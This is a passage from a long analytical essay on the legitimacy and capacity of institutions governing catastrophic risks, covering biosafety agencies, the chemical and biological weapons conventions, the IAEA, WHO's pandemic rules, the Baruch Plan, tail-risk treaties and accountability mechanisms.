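| Integrity | Conduct that matches its stated goals and procedures | Does it close dangerous laboratories in powerful countries too? |
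| Usable information | Facts that those who oversee it can understand and act on | Does it give clear reasons for each closure? |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can check its work and dispute its goals and who oversees it | Can independent scientists question its estimates of risk? |

They call democratic consent a "presumptive" requirement, meaning that an institution without it is probably illegitimate but might not be. The better an institution meets the criteria on rights, benefit and integrity, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

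The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil in the 1990s to pay for food while the country was under sanctions, is an example of a failure of integrity. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it humanitarian goods. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN did not follow its own oversight procedures. Randall Stone also found that the IMF relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful friends. A biosafety agency would have the same problem if it closed laboratories in Kenya but not in the United States.

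The criteria on information address the problem that outsiders seldom know how well an institution works. Buchanan and Keohane compare these outsiders to someone buying a used car, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it. This rule is sensible for trade or lending, but it works less well for dangerous research, because a full explanation of why a laboratory is dangerous might teach someone how to make the virus. The agency might have to let a few independent scientists see the details in confidence, and everyone else would have to trust those scientists.

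Institutions with overlapping authority can also disagree. A health body might order the laboratory to close while another body wants it to stay open to develop vaccines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nicole Roughan's view that neither need be supreme, because the authority of each depends on whether it consults the other and learns from it. This view fits a dispersed system well, but someone still has to decide whether the laboratory stays open while the two bodies consult.

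The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes between input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. State consent and democracy are mostly about input, Raz's account is mostly about output, and Buchanan and Keohane require some of each.

An agency that prevents rare disasters will find it hard to earn legitimacy through results. Suppose the laboratory really did have a 1 per cent chance per year of a catastrophic leak. If it stayed open for ten years, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of no leak. The agency would be right to close it, but people would see the country go without a vaccine, and would never know whether the closure had prevented a leak. The agency would therefore have to rely more on fair procedures and open reasoning than, for instance, a body that delivers vaccines.

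### Can the threat of extinction replace consent?

A government's right to run its own country doesn't obviously include a right to risk everyone else's lives, just as people don't usually think a dangerous driver has to consent to a speed limit. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that if states created an institution to prevent unjust wars, opposition from a democracy waging such a war would not deprive the institution of legitimacy.

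They also allow that an institution might fail one or two of their criteria and still be legitimate if there were no feasible alternative, if the situation without it were "sufficiently grim", and if it had the means and the will to correct its faults. Human extinction is surely grim enough. But the other conditions still apply, so an agency could not use the threat of extinction to excuse permanent faults or to reject a less oppressive alternative.

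David Estlund goes further with an idea he calls normative consent. If it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the refusal doesn't count. In his example, a flight attendant tells passengers to help the injured after a crash, and a passenger who refuses to accept the attendant's authority still has a duty to help as instructed. By analogy, a government that wrongly refused to join the biosafety agency would still be under its authority.

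This argument works best when everyone can see the danger and one person is the obvious choice to take charge, as after a plane crash. But if the United States and China each set up an agency to protect humanity from dangerous laboratories, the need for protection would not determine which agency other countries should obey. The philosopher John Simmons makes a related distinction between justifying states in general and showing that a particular state has the right to rule. Showing that the world needs a biosafety agency doesn't establish that a particular agency may give orders. Consent or a fair vote can decide between the rival agencies.

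The threat of extinction can also seem to justify too much. One low estimate is that 10¹⁶ people could live in future, even if humanity never leaves the Earth. If we multiply probabilities by lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives, more than are alive today. An official who accepted this reasoning could defend almost any cruelty, and nobody could check whether the cruelty had reduced the risk by one in a million or not at all.

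The threat of extinction can probably justify some authority over people who have not consented, but only if the evidence of danger is strong and the power goes no further than the danger requires. An order to close one laboratory could meet this test, while permanent surveillance of every biologist would need much stronger evidence.

### Experts and citizens

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) think that a small and unusual group has had too much influence over which risks humanity takes seriously. In *Democratising Risk*, they criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which holds that humans should use technology to become something better, that more happy lives make the world better, and that effects on the distant future often matter most. They argue that few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers were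 consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those would accept this approach.

These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's original definition, as Cremer and Kemp read it, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology. An agency with the power to prevent existential catastrophes could therefore oppose people content with such a future. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

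Advocates of making decisions about global catastrophic risks more democratic give three reasons. The future belongs to everyone, so everyone should have a say in it. Diverse groups often make better judgements than groups of similar experts. And voters are unlikely to approve a policy that might kill many of them. As evidence, advocates note that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching policies. Their main cautionary example is the United States, where the threat of nuclear war led to much more secrecy and to the president alone having the power to launch nuclear weapons.

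Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Famines and wars hurt voters in ways they can see, whereas many catastrophic risks are unfamiliar. The advantage of diverse groups also depends on their members knowing something about the problem and not all making the same mistakes. Nathan and Hyams cite research suggesting that the public doesn't see human extinction as uniquely bad compared with smaller catastrophes and doesn't expect it in the next 500 years. Cremer and Kemp could reply that the public may be right about how bad extinction is, since that is partly a question of values.

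The best argument for leaving decisions to a smaller group is that a vote may come too late. If infections double every three days, they grow about a hundredfold in 20 days. France's citizens' assembly on climate, with 150 randomly chosen members, took about nine months. Some dangers also require secrecy, and most citizens can't judge whether a change to a virus will make it spread between people. For similar reasons, democracies already let central banks set interest rates and judges decide trials.

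But elected parliaments gave central banks and courts these powers, and can change them. Cremer and Kemp could therefore reply that citizens can set the rules before an emergency and let experts apply them during one.

 

Experts can estimate that a laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, an average of 10,000 deaths a year. Whether a possible vaccine is worth that risk is a question of values, and virologists whose careers depend on the research are not neutral judges of it.

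For known dangers such as risky laboratories, a parliament or citizens' assembly has plenty of time to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the agency's scientists can then close a laboratory within hours if it exceeds the limit. Defenders of expert authority have a stronger case for unforeseen dangers, and they can answer that the worst danger may be one for which nobody wrote a rule. To prepare for it, citizens would have to give officials broad powers in advance, which Cremer and Kemp fear.

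### People who are not yet born

Future people can't vote or consent to anything, although a catastrophe could prevent them from existing. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* argues that elected officials neglect them partly because elections come every few years, and suggests commissioners or parliamentary committees to represent their interests. Under these proposals, representatives would generally speak for future people but not vote on their behalf. If 10¹⁶ future people had one vote each, their votes would outnumber those of the living by more than a million to one, and whoever cast them would have dictatorial power.

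Founders Pledge counts the creation of such bodies in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom as successes, but creating a body does not necessarily change decisions. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. The government sends parliament a report on long-term issues once each term, and the committee responds. This has made Finnish politicians discuss the future regularly, but the committee mostly gives advice, and it is hard to name a major policy it changed by itself.

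Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, under a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations, but can't overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The First Minister also cited the cost, which was more than £1 billion, and the damage to the environment, so the commissioner's opposition was only part of the reason.

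Israel tried a stronger version in 2001, when its parliament created a commissioner who could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills, which could delay them. When the commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another. This is only one case, but it suggests that a commissioner who annoys people alive today may not last, because future people can't defend their representative.

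It is also unclear what gives a commissioner for future people any authority, since nobody can ask those people whether they would accept a small risk of a pandemic in return for better vaccines. The commissioner can safely say that they would not want to inherit a ruined planet, and can make a government explain its reasons in public. On anything more controversial, the commissioner is offering a personal opinion, which is a good reason to let the commissioner speak and delay decisions but not make them.

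### What makes people accept international organisations

Realists in international relations would doubt that legitimacy affects what governments do, since they expect states to cooperate only superficially. Buchanan and Keohane reply that moral reasons can sustain support for an institution when self-interest changes or threats stop being believable. The public can also pressure governments, as protesters did when they disrupted WTO meetings.

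Surveys can test what shapes these beliefs, but they can't show whether an institution has the right to rule. The most useful surveys are experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different information about an organisation and compare their answers. *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports such an experiment, run in four countries, on organisations that deal with the economy, security and climate change. The experiment varied what people were told about how democratic, competent and fair an organisation was, both in its procedure (how it makes decisions) and in its performance (what it achieves).

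Both procedure and performance affected whether people considered an organisation legitimate, and so did all three of these qualities. This is evidence against the idea that people care only about results or only about having a say. The range of qualities that mattered was widest for economic organisations, narrower for security ones and narrowest for climate ones. A biosafety agency therefore could not assume that the qualities that make a trade body legitimate in people's eyes would do the same for it.

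*Communication about Authority and Purpose* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) examines whether people also care about how much power an organisation has and what it is for. It uses a conjoint experiment, in which the features of invented organisations vary at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one. Among people in Germany and the United States, both power and purpose affected perceived legitimacy, even after accounting for procedure and performance. People might therefore see an agency differently once it gained the power to close laboratories, even if it worked as well and as fairly as before.

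People in Brazil, Germany, Indonesia and the United States also consider an international organisation more legitimate if they think its ideology is close to their own. This is a problem for any body that hopes its expertise will make it seem politically neutral. If people came to associate laboratory closures with their political opponents, better science might not regain their support.

These experiments measure what people say after reading a short description, but opinions about real agencies form over years of news and argument. Someone who approves of an invented agency may feel differently about a real one that closes a laboratory where their neighbors work. The results are therefore better evidence of which features matter than of how much support a real agency would have.

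People also learn about distant organisations mostly from others. Another experiment in *Legitimacy Politics* (2023) tested messages about five organisations, including the UN, the IMF and the European Union, on people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Messages from member governments and campaigning groups changed opinions more than the organisations' own messages did. A government ordered to close its laboratory would therefore be well placed to turn its citizens against the agency, and the agency would need other governments and independent scientists to defend the decision.

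## How institutions gain the capacity to act

An agency's capacity to act depends on its mandate, money, information, staff, decision rule and means of enforcement. The mandate sets out what the agency may do, but an agency with the right to close a dangerous laboratory may still have no inspector to send there. The decision rule determines how many members must agree before the agency acts. Enforcement covers what the agency or its members can do to a state that ignores the decision.

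| Part | Who grants it | Who can withhold it | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Members, by treaty or vote | States that stay out, leave or block the vote | Naming the users of chemical weapons in Syria |
| Money | Members, through dues and gifts | Any large contributor | Cuts at the World Health Organization |
| Information | States that report, admit inspectors or share intelligence | The state with something to hide | Iraq's secret nuclear programme |
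| Staff | Members, when they approve posts or lend experts | Members that refuse to pay for posts | Removing Syria's chemical weapons |
| Decision rule | The founding treaty | Any member, if the rule is consensus | Faster cuts in CFCs |
| Enforcement | States willing to punish a violator | States strong enough to protect it | Syria's agreement to disarm |

### Why states delegate, and why they hold back

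States often let an organisation act for them within limits that they set and can later change, an arrangement political scientists call delegation. One inspectorate costs less than 190 national ones, and a government that would not believe its rival's account of a chemical factory may believe a neutral inspector's.

Governments also have reasons to keep the organisation weak. It may pursue its own aims, or those of its most powerful member, and its inspectors may take trade or military secrets. So governments write narrow mandates, approve funding only a year or two at a time, choose the organisation's leaders and keep the right to leave.

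The choice of leader has mattered a great deal at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2000 its members unanimously gave the first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second term. Two years later the United States accused him of mismanagement and persuaded the members to dismiss him, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. Bustani said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there before the American invasion. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but by then the OPCW had a new head. Whatever the true reason, later directors could see that they might lose their jobs if they annoyed the United States, the largest contributor.

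### Two weapons conventions

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) each ban an entire category of weapons, and almost every state belongs to both, but they differ greatly in their capacity to act.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members | 193 | 189 |
| Staff | About 500 (2019) | 4 |
| Annual budget | €82.9 million (2026) | Just over $2.1 million (2024) |
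| Routine inspections | 210 at industrial sites planned for 2026 | None |
| Reports from members | Compulsory, and inspectors check them | 113 in the record year, unchecked |
| If a member suspects a breach | Inspection at short notice | Complaint to the Security Council |
| If members disagree | Two-thirds majority decides | Nothing happens |

The OPCW had a budget of about €70 million and the BWC's support unit had three staff when Rhodes and Kemp compared them in 2019. The unit has since gained one person, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The small budget in the table comes from *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introductory booklet with figures from September 2024. The OPCW's budget (OPCW 2025) has risen by 18 per cent since 2019, but consumer prices in the Netherlands,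 where it is based, have risen by more than a quarter, so it can probably buy less than before. About 40 per cent of its budget pays for verification.

Chemical inspections work because national laws reach individual companies. In Britain, anyone who works with certain toxic chemicals must supply data and admit OPCW inspectors, and officials deal with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, although none did in the convention's first 28 years. The BWC has nothing similar. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the suspected state or one of its allies may have a veto.

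Syria's chemical disarmament shows how quickly an institution can act when it already has trained staff. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) arrived in Damascus four days after its council approved the plan, and by June 2014 the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country. The OPCW could not have recruited and trained that team in four days. But Syria agreed to disarm because it feared American air strikes, and the OPCW has no military force of its own.

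Syria had not declared all of its chemical weapons programme, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. After the government fell in December 2024, its successor began to help the inspectors. A UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred undeclared sites may have been involved in the old programme (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

For years the OPCW could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to say who. A joint team with the UN identified those responsible until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to take over the task. Their investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in the town of Douma. The wider mandate was possible only because the OPCW, unlike the Security Council, can decide by a two-thirds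 majority. However, the OPCW can impose only weak penalties, such as suspending a member's right to vote, as it did to Syria in 2021.

### Why the biological convention stayed weak

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over inspections from 1995 to 2001, when the United States rejected the draft agreement. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats but expose the secrets of American companies and biological defence programmes. This argument has some merit. A useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a laboratory can grow a germ from a few cells, often with the same equipment that makes vaccines. Routine visits might well have missed much of the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which continued for years after the country ratified the convention.

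The difficulty of inspection doesn't explain why the BWC's support unit has only four people. Rhodes and Kemp also criticise the convention's very limited ability to track new science, work that staff could do without entering a laboratory.

In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification on its agenda, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group missed that date, and after its August 2026 session it had only five negotiating days left before a conference of all members in 2027, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science, mainly on when and how it would report. They were still far apart on transfers of biological materials and technology, which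 some governments want to make easier for peaceful purposes and others want to remain free to refuse.

The group can adopt its report only by consensus, which gives each of the 189 members a veto. Even if each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be 15 per cent. Consensus also rewards a government for threatening to object even when it could accept the result.

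The ozone treaty has a more useful rule. A two-thirds majority, including most rich and most developing members, can speed up cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without a new ratification. In 1990 the members replaced their original target of halving CFCs with an end to production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. They reached both decisions by consensus, but any state that held out knew the others could outvote it, which probably made agreement easier.

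Even a good decision rule doesn't guarantee that members will pay. The German Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025) reported that the organisation's members had agreed on the budget for 2026 and 2027 by consensus, for the first time since 2018. At that point 32 members were behind with their dues. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that a year later the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, called the situation "precarious", and the organisation may have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria just when the country has a government that will let inspectors in. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) adds that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

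### The Baruch Plan

Governments once considered an inspectorate far stronger than the OPCW. In early 1946 a group of advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not keep countries from building atomic bombs. Inspectors would have to prove that no uranium had gone missing from any nationally owned reactor or enrichment plant, and a government could seize its own plants overnight. If an international body owned all the plants instead, it would be illegal for a country to have one at all, so inspectors would only have to find it.

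Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a version of this plan to the UN in June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. It would license safer uses and search for secret nuclear work. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the controls were working.

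Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

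The order of the steps was an obstacle because each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to let foreign surveyors in and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would also still have known how to make more. Gromyko's terms would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

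Better terms might not have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had brought him designs from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations, which did little to win his trust. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen the original study, saw little point in fighting over the veto, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war whatever the voting rules were. A world authority would face the same problem unless it was stronger than any of its members.

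### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, has much less power than Baruch's authority would have had. Countries own their nuclear plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. For the first two decades, inspectors mostly checked these declarations at agreed points inside declared plants. The agency could ask to make a "special inspection" elsewhere, but in those years it never did so to look for a secret site.

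Throughout the 1980s, Iraq passed the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular inspections at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked towards a bomb in other buildings there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to accept inspections anywhere. That June, inspectors chased a convoy of lorries and photographed its cargo while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The lorries were carrying parts of calutrons, machines for enriching uranium, from a programme on which Iraq had spent billions of dollars without the agency's knowledge.

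The inspectors had followed their rules, which required them to account for the material that Iraq declared. In 1992 the agency's governing board therefore confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. North Korea was the first serious test of this power. It claimed to have separated plutonium only once, but decay products in samples that inspectors wiped from surfaces showed that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency had excellent information but no means of enforcement, and the Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. A deal with the United States later froze plutonium production for about eight years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

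In 1997 the board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must describe all its nuclear activities, from uranium mines to waste, as well as related research and the factories that make key equipment. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and take samples there. More than 140 states have brought such agreements into force. But the agreements are voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse. Iran applied one for several years and then stopped in 2021.

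Good information also does little if a powerful state is unwilling to accept it. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. He was right, but the United States still invaded two weeks later.

### Money and mandate at the World Health Organization

WHO has long relied on donations, as it did during the smallpox campaign. Compulsory dues made up about $1.15 billion, or 17 per cent, of its $6.83 billion budget for 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest was voluntary, and donors had reserved most of that for purposes they chose. If no donor cares about preparing for an unknown disease, WHO has little money for it. In 2022 its members agreed to raise their dues in steps until they equal half of the 2022–23 base budget, which excludes polio eradication and emergency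 operations. They aim to reach that level by 2030–31.

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and left a year later. It had been responsible for 22 per cent of members' dues and supplied roughly 15 per cent of WHO's total income. When the country joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on condition that it paid what it owed, but it left with about $260 million unpaid. WHO cut its proposed base budget for 2026 and 2027 by a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and planned to shrink its workforce by almost a quarter by mid-2026.

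Higher dues would not have prevented this. If dues had covered half of the budget, losing a member that paid 22 per cent of them would still have cut the budget by 11 per cent. Dues protect an organisation from donors who stay but change their minds, but to survive the loss of its largest member, it needs reserves or a lower limit on any one member's share.

WHO has one unusually strong legal power. Its assembly can adopt regulations on the spread of disease that bind every member that doesn't object by a deadline, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that join it. Members used this power in June 2024 to amend the International Health Regulations, the main rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The amendments, which took effect in September 2025, added a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and required each country to name an authority responsible for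 carrying out the rules. They don't bind the United States, which rejected them.

WHO's members made the Pandemic Agreement an ordinary treaty and adopted it in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States took no part in the final negotiations, according to *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. The agreement explicitly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. This tightly limits the authority members delegated, and without the limit some governments would probably not have voted for it.

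The Pandemic Agreement's central bargain is still unfinished. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. A later arrangement solved part of the problem, but only for influenza. An annex to the agreement would extend the idea to other dangerous pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

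Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, describes the disputes that remained in September. Delegates had not agreed on which germs count as having "pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases should take part, or whom an advisory group should report to. These questions determine what a country has to hand over and who can trace its use. In November the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (News.at, 2026).

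The target for finalizing the annex is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). PAHO, WHO's regional body for the Americas, explains that no state can sign the agreement until members adopt the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement for it to come into force. If a pandemic began in the next year or two, the regulations would therefore be in force, but there would be no binding promise to share vaccines.

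### One national office or many ministries

International rules depend on national governments to carry them out, and within a government nobody may be responsible for a catastrophic risk. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) argue that New Zealand should put one office in charge of watching all such risks. They say that ministries are busy with daily work, that each thinks its own risks are important, and that none can compare a pandemic with a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. New Zealand's pandemic plans concentrated on influenza and did not consider closing the border, which became its main defence against COVID-19. Its national risk register was secret, and its disaster strategy dealt mostly with natural hazards such as earthquakes.

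Boyd and Wilson compare eight possible arrangements. A team in the prime minister's department would be close to power but would tend towards secrecy and could serve political ends. A ministry for the future would have to please its minister. New Zealand's chief science adviser began a series of reports on risk, but it ended when his term finished and the government changed. Boyd and Wilson prefer a parliamentary commissioner with secure funding and a legal duty to report in public, probably working with a committee of members of parliament. They admit that a government can ignore a commissioner, as New Zealand's government sometimes seems to do with its commissioner for the environment.

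Such an office would mainly rank risks by how much harm the country could avoid each year. Suppose that floods have a 10 per cent chance per year of killing 100 New Zealanders, and that a nuclear winter has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 1 million through famine. The expected deaths are 10 a year from floods and 100 from nuclear winter. If the same budget could prevent half of the flood deaths but only 2 per cent of the famine deaths, it would save an expected five lives a year if spent on floods and two if spent on famine. If planning for emergency crops could prevent 20 per cent of the famine deaths, it would save 20 lives a year and the ranking would reverse. A flood agency has no reason to make this comparison. But nobody knows the 1 in 10,000 figure to within a factor of ten, so whoever sets it may also determine the ranking.

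The case for leaving risks with ministries is stronger than Boyd and Wilson acknowledge. Ministries have the staff and legal powers to act, and a commissioner would have neither. If one office overlooks a danger, everyone who relies on it may overlook it too. New Zealand's record in 2020 supports both sides. It had the wrong plan, yet its death rate was among the lowest of any rich country because the government acted quickly. Being an island with several weeks' warning also helped. A central office would avoid most of these problems if it compared risks and could require ministers to answer in public, while ministries kept their budgets and duties.

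The United States took a more modest step with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The bill originally proposed a committee drawn from several agencies, but the final law required the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to coordinate an assessment of the risks, plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and test the plan in an exercise. The research organisation RAND published the assessment in October 2024. It covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI, and RAND judged that the last four were becoming more dangerous.

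The law put six very different risks into one official document, something separate ministries would have been unlikely to do. But it created no permanent office to follow up on the findings, and it requires a new report only every ten years, which is often enough for supervolcanoes but far too seldom for AI.

### Treaties that tighten by themselves

Even a well-prepared government may wait for others to act when a danger crosses borders. Rhodes and Kemp want to explore "tail risk treaties" for such cases. (Tail risks are the unlikely, extreme outcomes at the far end of a probability distribution.) States would agree in advance on a warning sign and on which duties would automatically increase if it appeared. For example, they might promise to double their planned emissions cuts if measurements showed that a major ocean current was close to collapse.

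If states agree in advance on the extra duties they will take on in an emergency, they don't have to start negotiating in the middle of one, and some of them don't yet know whether they will gain or lose from those duties. Aid agencies already do something similar for famine. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* reports that forecasts from the FEWS NET network can automatically release money and supplies, but that climate tipping points have no such link between warning and response.

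Choosing the trigger is the hard part, as the World Bank discovered with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. From 2017 the facility sold bonds to investors, who would lose some of their money if an outbreak met set conditions. For Ebola, one condition was at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020, but it barely crossed the border, so the bonds paid nothing. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but the outbreak did not meet all the conditions until 31 March 2020, when the virus had already reached most of the world. The Bank closed the facility the following year.

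A looser trigger would have paid earlier but caused more false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an ocean current is approaching collapse. A sensitive warning system detects 90 per cent of real dangers but gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe cases. If it goes off, the chance that the danger is real is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or 32 per cent. A stricter system that gives a false alarm in only 1 per cent of safe cases, but misses half of real dangers, would be right 72 per cent of the times it went off.

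If extra cuts would prevent a collapse that does 20 times as much damage as the cuts cost, they are worth making whenever the chance of collapse is above 5 per cent. The sensitive trigger is then clearly better for the world as a whole, though it may not be better for every state. Countries around the North Atlantic would suffer most from the collapse of its currents, while a distant coal exporter would bear much of the cost of a false alarm. They would probably want different triggers, and each could find scientists who honestly supported its choice.

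Writing a number into a treaty also doesn't solve the problem that Barrett and Dannenberg's students had with uncertain thresholds. Every state would know exactly when its duties increased, but not when ignoring them would lead to catastrophe. Once the number was reached, a state could still hope that the others would make the cuts. A tail risk treaty would therefore need penalties as well, and these would be easier to agree on before the number was reached.

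Somebody also has to decide whether the trigger has been met. A panel of scientists may be slow to declare an emergency that will cost their governments billions, and a country may undercount its own cases if the count sets off restrictions. One remedy is to make action the default. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A tail risk treaty could work the same way, so that a few reluctant states could not block the response by refusing to agree that the danger was real.

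Smaller groups of countries might agree sooner. Global Tipping Points' *Governance of Earth system tipping points* (2023) recommends that countries around a shared danger, such as the loss of the Amazon rainforest, consider building their own warning systems and preparing together for the effects. Eight countries and one French territory share the Amazon basin, and they could agree on a trigger for fighting fires and stopping clearance much more easily than 190 countries could. But they could do little about the warming that dries the forest, because most of the emissions come from elsewhere.

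## Accountability and emergency powers

A treaty whose restrictions tighten when a warning sign appears gives considerable power to whoever decides that it has appeared. People burdened by that decision will want to question it, and officials may reply that there isn't time. Whether the officials are right depends on how well their institution already works.

An institution's budget and staff limit how much it can achieve at any given level of accountability. Once it reaches that limit, it can become more accountable only by giving up some speed, secrecy or independence. But if it is well below the limit because its officials take bribes or hide their mistakes, it can become more accountable and more capable at the same time.

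Suppose two relief agencies each have $100 million, and an audit would cost each $2 million. The first agency wastes 30 per cent of its spending. An audit would cut this to 10 per cent, raising its useful spending from $70 million to $88.2 million (0.9 × 98). The second wastes only 1 per cent. Even if an audit eliminated that waste, the agency's useful spending would fall from $99 million to $98 million, so only the well-run agency faces a trade-off between accountability and useful spending.

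Past failures are a good guide to whether more oversight would reduce an institution's capacity. If a sound decision was delayed by a committee's approval, or a leak ruined an operation, more oversight will probably reduce capacity somewhat. If nobody acted on a warning, or managers learned of a problem years late, more oversight would probably have helped. Comparisons also help. If one body is both faster and more open than another with the same task and budget, the slower one has room to improve. The answer can also differ within one institution. For example, an inspectorate may need to keep its informants' names secret, but rarely its travel expenses.

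Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish checks and balances, which require someone else's agreement before an action, from accountability, which comes afterwards. In a fast-growing epidemic, even a two-day wait for approval can do serious harm. An inquiry six months later doesn't delay the response, although officials who expect one may become more careful or more timid.

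### Seven ways to hold a global body to account

In Grant and Keohane's definition, accountability exists when some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and punish them if they haven't. Both sides have to accept the standards and the right to judge, so bombing a country to "hold it accountable" doesn't count. Keohane's *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003) listed eight mechanisms of accountability. Grant and Keohane's 2005 list leaves out elections, because global institutions have none. The table shows the remaining seven and the likely drawbacks of each.

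| Mechanism | Who judges | Effect on a global body | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Senior officials | Strong over staff, none over the head | Staff may hide bad news |
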